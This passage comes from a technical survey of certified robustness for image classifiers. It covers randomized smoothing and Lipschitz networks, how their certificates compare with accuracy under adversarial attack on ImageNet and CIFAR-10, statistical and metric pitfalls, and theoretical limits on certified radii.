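On average, false certificates therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason, but found the difference negligible. Most false certificates overstate the radius only slightly, and there may be no adversarial example within the reported radius.

The error rate matters more to someone who relies on many certificates. To be 99.9% sure that all of 1,000 certificates are valid, the error rate for each must be one in a million. Reaching the same maximum radius then takes about twice as many noisy copies. Certifying an image several times and keeping the largest radius also raises the error rate, to as much as 1% after ten attempts.

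### Estimates in place of bounds

A confidence bound is only valid for the quantity that the program actually sampled. This is the problem with Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, the method with which Lin and colleagues avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies. It works as follows:

1. Run the network once and calculate how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in the image.
2. Assume that this response stays proportional for noise of any size. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution of the class scores, to which the method adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
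3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is easier to sample from.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and calculate the confidence bound and radius as in ordinary smoothing.

The confidence bound covers only the fourth step, so drawing more samples can't show how well the Dirichlet distribution matches the network's votes on real noisy images.

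The second step is accurate only for small noise, and smoothing noise is large. Lin and colleagues prove that the error of the third step shrinks as the class scores vary less, but their proof assumes the Gaussian distribution from the second step. Their algorithm neither calculates these errors nor subtracts them from the radius. The reported radii are therefore estimates, although the paper describes them as formal guarantees.

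The paper's own results suggest that the estimates are far too high. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.5 for networks trained without noise.

| Data set | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 100,000 real votes | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 58.2 | 46.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 real votes | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 81.1 | 75.2 |

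A radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires the winning class to get at least 84% of the votes. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing estimates that the correct class reaches this share for 58.2% of ImageNet images, but counting the votes showed that it does so for only 0.2%. If both figures are for the same network, as the comparison implies, almost all of these certificates are invalid.

The method usually returns the ordinary network's own prediction. In effect, it assigns large radii to an undefended classifier, even though attacks within a radius of 0.5 can often fool such a classifier. Lin and colleagues measured certified accuracy and running time, but an attack within the reported radii would test the certificates more directly.

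A simple test is to run the network on 100 noisy copies of an image. If the method reports a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 and only 20 of the copies get the predicted label, the smoothing theorem does not support that radius. The same test works for *Accelerated Smoothing*, which predicts the vote counts with a second network.

### Too few test images

Most smoothing results come from small samples of images. If a method certifies a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

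1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% (±8.6 points) of 100 ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues had certified 71.1% (±2.8 points) of 1,000. The difference is 2.9 points with a margin of error of ±9, so the newer method could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 12 points better. To reduce this margin to ±3 points, each test would need about 1,700 images.

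The table shows the margin for a certified accuracy of about 72% at the sample sizes that ImageNet papers use.

| Test images | Margin of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| 250 | ±5.6 points | Shpilevskiy and colleagues |
| 500 | ±3.9 points | Cohen and colleagues |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | Carlini and colleagues |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | Lipschitz networks on the full test set |

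Comparing two networks on the same images can be more informative than these margins suggest. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 68% of their 100 images after training with random noise and 74% after training with adversarial noise. If the second network certified six more images and lost none, a difference this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it gained ten and lost four, the probability would be about 18%. Both cases give the same two percentages, so researchers using small test sets should publish the result for each image.

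Choosing the best noise level for each radius adds a small upward bias if researchers choose it on the same images that they report.

### Why the average certified radius can mislead

Many smoothing papers also report the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. This combines accuracy and robustness in one number, but very different classifiers can get the same score. One that certifies every image at a radius of 0.5 has the same average as one that certifies a fifth of them at 2.5 and misclassifies the rest.

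*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right for 10% of them, and no perturbation can change its prediction. With 100,000 votes, each correct image gets a radius of 3.81σ, so the average is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

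The average also depends heavily on easy images. Because the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), raising the top class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to the radius. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25σ, and raising the correct class's share from 5% to 45% usually adds nothing. A training method can therefore raise the average most easily by concentrating on images the network already classifies well.

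Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods increase the average certified radius while making networks less robust on hard images. They then deliberately discarded hard images during training and gave more weight to easy ones. With such methods, they reached the highest average certified radius reported for CIFAR-10 at the time.

Using more votes raises the maximum radius that can be certified, so a classifier whose votes are often unanimous gets a higher average radius without any change to the network. Average radii are therefore comparable only between papers that used the same number of votes.

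Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how pA, the correct class's share of the vote, is distributed over the test images. From this distribution and the noise level, a reader can calculate the certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of votes, and can see how many images the classifier gets wrong. A table of certified accuracy at several radii for one noise level is less detailed, but it also shows whether a high average comes from a small group of easy images.

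## Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack

Brau and colleagues write that Lipschitz-bounded networks have narrowed the gap between formal guarantees and empirical robustness. The word "gap" can refer to three different things:

- the difference between one classifier's certified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack, which requires both tests on the same network
- the difference between the best certified classifier and the best attack-tested one, which requires scores for the same norm and radius
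- the difference between the perturbation sizes that certification papers report and those that attack benchmarks use

These gaps have developed differently since 2019.

### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Most networks with high accuracy under attack were trained with adversarial training. For each training image, this method takes a few gradient steps to find a perturbation that increases the network's loss, then trains the network on the perturbed image with its correct label. This doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a few steps may miss the worst perturbation.

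AutoAttack then tests the finished network. Two of its four attacks follow the gradient of a loss, a third searches for the nearest point where the label changes, and the fourth needs only the network's outputs. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a network classified 92% of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A simple gradient attack reduced this to 58%, the first of AutoAttack's attacks to 54%, and the second to 52%.

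Even AutoAttack scores can differ between tests. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) gives 62.3% for its best ImageNet network, a transformer called Swin-L, at ℓ∞ 4/255. Croce and colleagues' benchmark lists 59.6% for the same network. Differences of two or three points between papers are therefore weak evidence of progress.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger networks. To save computation, they used small images and a weaker attack for most of the training, then larger images and a stronger attack for short stages at the end. They trained the largest network, which has 1 billion parameters, on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. This network's accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 was 71.0%, more than 11 points above the previous best, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%.

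More data helped more than a larger network did. With ImageNet alone, moving from a large to a huge transformer raised accuracy under a gradient attack by 0.2 points. Switching the large transformer to a bigger version of ImageNet added 1.4 points with the same amount of training, and training longer on that data added another 2.2.

### Results since 2019

The table lists leading ImageNet results by year, in percent. A dash means that none of the works compared here raised the figure.

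| Year | Smoothing, certified at ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing, certified at ℓ2 2 | Lipschitz, certified at ℓ2 36/255 | AutoAttack at ℓ2 2 | AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | 19 | – | – | 29.2 |
| 2020 | 57 | 25 | – | 22.1 | 38.1 |
| 2021 | – | 30.4 | – | 41.4 | – |
| 2022 | 77.8 | 42.2 | – | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| 2023 | – | – | 38.3 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 70.4 | 71.0 |
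| 2025 | – | – | 40.7 | – | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 41.2 | – | – |

The smoothing figures start with Cohen and colleagues' original classifiers and end with *DensePure*, which denoises each copy 40 times. The Lipschitz figures are for CHORD LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt.

The ℓ∞ scores up to 2023 come from Croce and colleagues' benchmark. The ℓ2 scores up to 2023 come from Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), who tested earlier networks alongside their own in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. Both 2024 scores are for Wang and colleagues' largest network.

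### Proving and attacking the same network

RobustBench lists both numbers for a small convolutional network from 2020 that was designed for verification. At ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. Although the proof is almost perfectly tight, the network is not very robust compared with the top network in the same table, which reaches 73.71%.

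In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took ImageNet images that their smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R and searched for adversarial examples beyond that radius. The attack succeeded for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. For more than half of the images, the certified radius was therefore at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table does not include smoothed classifiers. Their benchmark generally accepts only deterministic defences, because randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that this concern does not apply to defences with proofs, such as smoothing.

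Attacking diffusion denoised smoothing would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. An attack with 100 steps and 100 noisy copies per step needs 10,000 runs of the denoiser and classifier, as many as a certificate needs, plus the gradient calculations. At the speed Carlini and colleagues reported, this would take roughly 25 minutes per image.

Without an attack, clean accuracy still limits the possible gap.

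| Classifier | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 18 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 0.5 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 11.7 |
| *DensePure* (2022) | 0.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 6.2 |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 2 | 44 | 19 | 25 |
| *DensePure* (2022) | 2 | 67.8 | 42.2 | 25.6 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 10.6 |
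| LipNeXt (2026) | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 |

At radius 0.5, the possible range of true robust accuracy has shrunk from 18 points to about 6. At radius 2 the range has barely changed, although its limits are approximate because clean accuracy for smoothing usually excludes images for which no class receives half of the vote.

For Lipschitz networks, the largest possible gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has grown, but the actual gap may not have. Hu and colleagues report no attack on LipNeXt, so we can't measure how the actual gap has changed on ImageNet.

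Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results can be used to estimate a minimum gap between certified and true robust accuracy. Their network with a Lipschitz constant of 32 had a certified accuracy of 30.8% at radius 36/255 and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 41.9% at radius 0.5. True robust accuracy is at least as high at the smaller radius as at the larger one, so if AutoAttack missed few adversarial examples, certified accuracy at 36/255 was at least about 11 points below true robust accuracy. With a constant of 4, the figures were 62.1% and 51.8%, so the same comparison shows no gap. The training settings therefore affect how far certified accuracy falls below true robust accuracy.

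An attack can also expose a faulty certificate. Tobler and colleagues, cited by Brau and colleagues, found flaws in the reference software for GloRo, a method of training Lipschitz networks. The software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than valid certificates would allow.

### The best networks at the same radius

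In 2021, the best accuracy under attack at ℓ2 radius 2 was 11 points higher than the best certified accuracy. *DensePure* reduced the difference to 7 points in 2022. Certified accuracy has not improved since, while accuracy under attack has, so the difference grew to 14 points in 2023 and 28 in 2024.

Part of the 28 points comes from image size. An ℓ2 radius of 2 allows a smaller change per pixel value in a larger image. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, one of Singh and colleagues' networks scored 47.0% at radius 2 on 224×224 images and 56.2% on 320×320 images, without further training. Singh and colleagues found that the gain from larger images almost disappears if the radius grows in proportion to the image's side length.

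Wang and colleagues' largest network finished its training on images of 336 by 336 pixels. If they also tested it at that size, a radius of 2 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.88 grey levels, compared with 1.31 at 224 by 224. *DensePure*'s diffusion model works at 256 by 256, where a change of 0.88 grey levels per value corresponds to a radius of about 1.5. *DensePure* certifies 54.6% of images at that radius, which would reduce the difference from 28 points to about 16.

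The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has widened. Accuracy under attack rose from 56.2% for a network tested at 320 by 320 pixels to 70.4% for one probably tested at 336 by 336, while the best certified result stayed the same.

The attack-tested networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so their ℓ2 scores are partly a side effect of that training. For example, when Singh and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small network with two convolutions, its accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2 rose from 28.9% to 40.2%, but its accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 4/255 rose only from 37.1% to 37.6%. A network trained against ℓ2 perturbations would probably score higher at ℓ2, so the gap may be larger than the table suggests. The use of ℓ∞ training also explains how the certified figure for 2020 could be higher than the attack-tested one.

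Extra training data cannot explain the best attack-tested network's lead in 2023. That network had 87 million parameters and used only standard ImageNet, whereas *DensePure*'s classifier had 305 million parameters and more training data. The 2024 network, however, trained on roughly a thousand times as many distinct images as standard ImageNet contains, so its larger lead does not measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. A smoothed classifier trained on similar data would be a fairer comparison.

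The best attack-tested network has no published ℓ2 score at smaller radii. If the attacks are as effective there as at radius 2, its measured accuracy would have to lie between 70.4%, its score at radius 2, and 83.9%, its clean accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | *DensePure*, certified | LipNeXt, certified | Wang and colleagues, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.8 | – | between 70.4 and 83.9 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 22.4 | between 70.4 and 83.9 |
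| 2 | 42.2 | – | 70.4 |

At radius 0.5, *DensePure* is at most about 6 points behind and may be ahead. In 2022, its certified accuracy at this radius was already higher than the 73.8% clean accuracy of XCiT-L12, which had that year's best attack scores in the table, so XCiT-L12's accuracy under attack must be lower.

This comparison favours certification, because networks trained for ℓ∞ 4/255 give up clean accuracy to withstand much larger perturbations. A network trained only for ℓ2 radius 0.5 would probably do better. Even so, smoothing has closed most of the gap at radius 0.5, but the gap at radius 2 has widened.

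Lipschitz networks show no such progress on ImageNet. At radius 1, LiResNet was at least about 42 points behind the best attack-tested network in 2023, and LipNeXt is at least about 48 points behind the 2024 network. These are minimums because they use attack scores at radius 2, so they don't show exactly how much the gap has changed. LipNeXt also trained on far less data than the 2024 network.

### A cross-check on CIFAR-10

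CIFAR-10 has published results for both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at ℓ2 radius 0.5. The best accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and colleagues' tables rose from 69.2% in 2019 to 82.3% in 2021 and 85.0% in 2023. Wu, Song and colleagues raised it to 86.1% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

A smoothed network trained on noisy images with the 2019 method has a certified accuracy of 42.8%, and Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned network reached 63.8% in 2022. The gap between smoothing and the best attack-tested network fell from about 26 points in 2019 to 19 in 2022, then rose to 22 in 2025.

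Lipschitz papers usually report CIFAR-10 results up to a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Certified accuracy at that radius rose from 36.0% in 2021 to 55.8% for LipNeXt in 2026. The gap between certified accuracy at this radius and accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 fell from about 46 percentage points to 30. Both gaps are somewhat underestimated because the certificates cover a smaller radius, but they support Brau and colleagues' claim that the gap is narrowing on CIFAR-10.

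Much of this progress had come by 2022, when a network with AOL layers certified 49.0%. These layers rescale their weights so that they never increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt has a larger advantage over this network in clean accuracy, 92.7% compared with 71.6%.

Training data also affects the comparison. In Croce and colleagues' tables, a 2020 network scored 80.5% with extra data, and the same design scored 74.5% without it. Carlini and colleagues' 63.8% is only about 11 points below 74.5%, although their method also uses a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

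Generated images improve adversarially trained transformers more than Lipschitz networks. Wu and colleagues measured 56.9% accuracy under a gradient attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10 photographs alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated. Brau and colleagues report that generated images raise the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8%.

Accuracy under attack may improve slowly from here. Brau and colleagues cite a 2024 scaling study whose best network reached about 74% at ℓ∞ 8/255 after training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ operations. Under the study's formula, accuracy has a limit of about 90%, and approaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore narrow if certification keeps improving, even at its recent pace.

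### Certificates and attack benchmarks use different radii

The main attack benchmark for ImageNet still uses ℓ∞ 4/255. The leaders in Croce and colleagues' table are:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| *A Comprehensive Study*, Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| MixedNUTS, two networks combined | 81.48 | 58.50 |

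The table does not include Wang and colleagues' network, which would lead it by 11 points. The threat model is still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) used four networks trained for ℓ∞ 4/255 and 17 more from RobustBench.

Papers on randomized smoothing have reported ℓ2 radii from 0.5 to 3 since 2019, while papers on Lipschitz networks mostly use 36/255 (about 0.14) on ImageNet. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

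A smaller ℓ∞ budget allows a rough comparison. *DensePure* certifies 25.8% of images at ℓ2 radius 3, which at 256 by 256 pixels covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1.7 grey levels. One of Singh and colleagues' convolutional networks, with 89 million parameters, is 66.9% accurate under attacks of up to two grey levels. The certified figure is about 41 points lower, even though its ℓ∞ budget is smaller.

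This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because a certificate at ℓ2 radius 3 also covers many perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit excludes. It still shows that current ℓ2 certificates guarantee little about robustness on the standard attack benchmark.

Networks tested under attack also lose accuracy quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. The same convolutional network's accuracy falls from 75.9% on clean images to 56.1% at ℓ∞ 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned it for 8/255, which raised its accuracy at that perturbation size to 33.2% but lowered its clean accuracy to 71.7%.

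### How scores fall under stronger attacks

Accuracy under attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench records several cases on CIFAR-10 in which researchers added a component to an adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, in percent.

| Added component | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
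| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three components seemed to make the network more robust, but under the best known attack each combination scored below the original network. For MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's features, the stronger attack replaced this operation with a smoother approximation when calculating gradients. For the neural ODE block, which processes features with a differential equation, adding adversarial examples made for the original network to the attack was enough to bring the score below the original network's.

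The drop can be much larger. A defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 7.40% under one run of a gradient attack from AutoAttack combined with 30 restarts of Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs only the network's outputs.

Diffusion purification has had the same problem. It adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any perturbation, and classifies the result. An effective attack needs gradients through all of the denoising steps, averaged over the random noise, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Early evaluations used approximations that needed less computation and produced high scores, which fell when later attacks calculated the gradients more accurately. Brau and colleagues list denoising front ends among the defences with this history.

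Diffusion denoised smoothing can use the same diffusion model as purification, but its guarantee covers every perturbation within the certified radius, including those that no current attack can find. A better attack could lower *DensePure*'s accuracy at radius 0.5, but not below the certified 77.8% on the tested images, apart from the small error rate of the sampling. Purification without a certificate has no guaranteed minimum accuracy.

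## Why the certified radius is hard to enlarge

On ImageNet, certified accuracy has come close to accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but not at larger radii. Some explanations for the gap at larger radii are theorems, whose assumptions may not fit real photographs, and others are measurements of particular networks or conjectures.

### Larger radii need more noise

With 10,000 noisy copies, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, so larger radii need more noise (a higher σ), which makes the image harder to recognise. Carlini and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ImageNet of 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

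The best possible accuracy on single noisy copies cannot rise with σ, because anyone can turn a lightly noisy copy into a heavily noisy one by adding more noise. How steeply accuracy falls is an empirical question, and better denoisers and classifiers have already made the decline less steep.

The usual attack benchmark for ImageNet allows ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and an ℓ2 certificate must have a radius of 6.1 to cover them. The table shows how much noise is needed to certify that radius when the vote of 10,000 copies is unanimous and when the lower bound on pA is 99%.

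| ℓ∞ perturbation | ℓ2 radius that covers it | σ with a unanimous vote | σ with pA = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Even with a unanimous vote, certifying against perturbations of 4/255 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.9, nearly twice the full range from black to white. Using 100,000 noisy copies lowers the required standard deviation only to 1.6.

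The colour values in ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.23, so noise of 1.9 is about eight times as strong as the picture. Averaging blocks of 8 by 8 pixels would reduce the noise to 0.24, about the same strength as the picture, but would leave an image of only 28 by 28 pixels. A denoiser can do better than averaging, but it is still limited by the information in the noisy image.

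In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' tests at σ = 2, single-step diffusion denoising gave a correct prediction with a nonzero certified radius for 26.8% of photographs. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues certified a radius of three times the noise level for about a fifth of the photographs they classified correctly. If the same proportion held at σ = 2, about 6% of photographs would have a certified radius of 6, three times the noise level.

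### Why small changes to every pixel are hard to certify

In 2020, three groups proved that the gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates also occurs with noise distributions other than the Gaussian. Kumar, Levine and colleagues give the simplest argument in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020). They assume that the noise for each colour value is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ.

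If a base classifier looks only at an image's total brightness, an attacker can overturn the vote by raising every colour value by a small multiple of σ/√d, where d is the number of values. Random noise partly cancels out when summed over the d values, so it changes the total by only about σ√d, while raising every value by ε changes the total by εd. On ImageNet at σ = 1, σ/√d is two thirds of a grey level.

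A certificate based only on vote shares has to hold for every base classifier with those shares, including this one. Kumar and colleagues derive the following limit on the ℓ∞ radius from the shares p₁ and p₂ of the two leading classes, for p₁ of at least one half:

radius ≤ σ / (2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂)

With σ = 1, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the limit on the ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is 4.6 grey levels. Gaussian noise already certifies 1.5, so no other noise of this kind could do much more than triple the radius. Noise drawn uniformly from an interval does far worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that even its ℓ2 radius is below 2√3 × σ/√d, which is 0.009 on ImageNet at σ = 1.

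Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent noise. They show that if a noise distribution guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier whenever the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds δ, its variance must grow in proportion to d, the total number of colour values, for 99% of those values.

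The proof starts from the requirement that the noise can't be reliably distinguished from the same noise shifted by an allowed perturbation. Otherwise, a base classifier could detect the shift and change its vote. Among the perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of ε, we can choose at least d/2 that are perpendicular to each other and have an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. The noise must be large enough in each of these directions to hide the shift. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of its sizes in these directions add up, so the noise must be large overall.

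This theorem shows how fast the noise must grow, but it gives little information about how much noise is needed on ImageNet. For an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and a gap of 0.5, its formula requires an average noise level of at least 0.3, while Gaussian smoothing needs 9.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which holds even if every image has a different noise distribution. It treats smoothing as a map from each image to a distribution of noisy copies. A useful map must give nearby images distributions that are hard to tell apart, so that the vote is stable, and give images at a distance of 1 or more noticeably different distributions, so that the vote is informative. A geometric property of the norm, called its cotype, limits how well any map can do both. For ℓ∞, the certified radius is at most a constant divided by √d.

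The second requirement is demanding for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ only in one colour value, 0 in the first and 1 in the second, are at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The noise must leave even these two distinguishable, but an image classifier does not need to tell them apart. The theorem therefore does not rule out a smoothed classifier that ignores single pixels and recognises larger shapes.

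### The ℓ2 radius does not shrink with image size

The formula for the certified ℓ2 radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), does not contain the number of pixels, so the same noise level and vote share give the same radius at any image size. These results therefore do not mean that smoothing gives smaller ℓ2 radii on larger images. Kumar and colleagues state that the dependence on d they prove for higher norms does not apply to the ℓ2 norm.

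A 2021 theorem limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a certain share of the noise, where d is the input dimension. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the √d factors cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) rely on this theorem in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, but write that the upper bound falls in proportion to 1/√d. The curve in their paper falls because they set σ to 1/√d, which reduces the noise as the image grows.

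Larger images can allow larger ℓ2 radii. Suppose a classifier works well on 112 by 112 pixel images with a noise level of 0.25. To use it on 224 by 224 images, one can add noise of 0.5 and average each 2-by-2 block of pixels. Averaging halves the noise to 0.25, so the votes stay the same, but the certified radius doubles. A change spread evenly over all colour values also has twice the ℓ2 norm on the larger image, so the largest certified change per value stays the same.

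Carlini and colleagues' results are consistent with this. As σ rose from 0.25 to 1, clean accuracy fell by 23 points on ImageNet but by 39 points (from 88.1% to 49.5%) on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. The two tests used different classifiers and denoisers, so image size may not be the only reason for the difference.

The averaging example also weakens the argument by Blum and colleagues, who expect from their theorem that the required noise will overwhelm the useful information in large images and make the smoothed classifier trivial. This does not follow if a larger image shows the same scene in more detail, because averaging can remove noise that grows in proportion to √d. It would follow if recognising the class depended on details only a pixel wide. Experiments are needed to determine how well a classifier can recognise ImageNet classes at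 σ = 1.9.

### Using more information than the vote share

The theorems also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares under one kind of noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that this restriction, rather than smoothing itself, causes the limits. It compares the usual certificate with a perfect one, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier.

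In one example, the wrong class occupies a narrow cone with its tip at the image, and the noise is uniform within a ball. Moving the image into the cone hardly changes the vote, because in many dimensions the cone is a tiny part of the ball. The usual certificate has to allow for a much worse arrangement of the classes with the same vote share. As the number of dimensions grows, this certificate can certify nothing, even though the perfect certificate is almost as good as possible.

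Ettedgui and colleagues also found signs of this problem in real networks. They took three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise and slightly enlarged the ball from which they drew the noise. This raised the correct class's share of the vote for nearly half of the correctly classified images. They prove that the usual certificate cannot be the best possible for such images.

Testing the base classifier with several other kinds of noise would improve the certificate without changing the smoothed classifier's predictions. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough kinds of noise bring the certificate as close as desired to the perfect one. But their construction divides the space of images into a grid whose number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting the range of each colour value in two would already give 2^150,528 cells for an ImageNet picture. Prior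 knowledge of the classifier's boundary can greatly reduce this number, but nobody has it for a large network.

For the classifier that Cohen and colleagues attacked, even a perfect certificate could not have doubled the radius on 53% of images, because the attack succeeded within twice the certified radius.

### Double sampling

A practical version of this idea uses just one additional kind of noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a second vote using only the shorter noise vectors.

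Suppose the correct class gets 90% of the ordinary vote. The usual certificate must allow for a flat class boundary at a distance of 1.28σ. Noise of half the usual length would cross that boundary in about 0.5% of cases. If 50,000 copies with this shorter noise produce no wrong votes, the boundary cannot be at that distance, and the certified radius can be larger.

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for this test because in high dimensions almost all of it has nearly the same length, σ√d. Li and colleagues therefore use a generalised Gaussian distribution, whose samples vary much more in length. They prove that if the base classifier makes no mistakes on noise below a certain length, the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for a large enough image. This length limit must be high enough to include a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise.

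If ImageNet pictures are large enough for the theorem to apply, the guaranteed radius is 7.8σ, and a noise level of about 0.8 would cover ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. But no finite sample can prove that the classifier never errs on short noise. Even after 50,000 unanimous votes, up to about 0.015% of the short noise could still cause wrong labels. Li and colleagues show that allowing for this uncertainty quickly suppresses the radius's growth with √d.

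Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the noise by changing the exponent in its formula from 2 to other values (*Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*). The table shows certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, for networks trained on noisy images without any additional training method. The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the other two from Shu and colleagues.

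| Noise | Votes used | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Gaussian | one kind | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Generalised Gaussian | two kinds | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
| The same with exponent 8 | two kinds | 50.8 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | two kinds | 51.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 11.4 |

Double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 2 by 5 points, and the new exponent added another 2. The largest gain from the exponent was 6.4 points, at radius 3.25. But ordinary Gaussian noise was better at every radius in the table, and Shu and colleagues think their improvements probably approach it as a limit. Cohen and colleagues' original method had already reached certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3 in 2019.

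Exponents below 2 gave the smallest radii, although in theory they should have given the largest. Shu and colleagues attribute this to real networks making mistakes on short noise vectors. Li and colleagues suggest that training methods designed for double sampling could help, since existing methods are designed for the usual certificate.

### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia and colleagues try to avoid the problem by working in fewer dimensions. Their method has the same name as Sun and colleagues' Dual Randomized Smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each image, but is unrelated to it. It works as follows:

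1. Divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. The pixels on one diagonal of each block form the first half-image, and the others form the second.
2. Add noise to each half-image and classify its noisy copies with a separate network.
3. Add the two networks' vote shares for each class and choose the class with the highest total.

If the winner has the vote shares p and q in the two halves, the certified radius is

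R = (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q))

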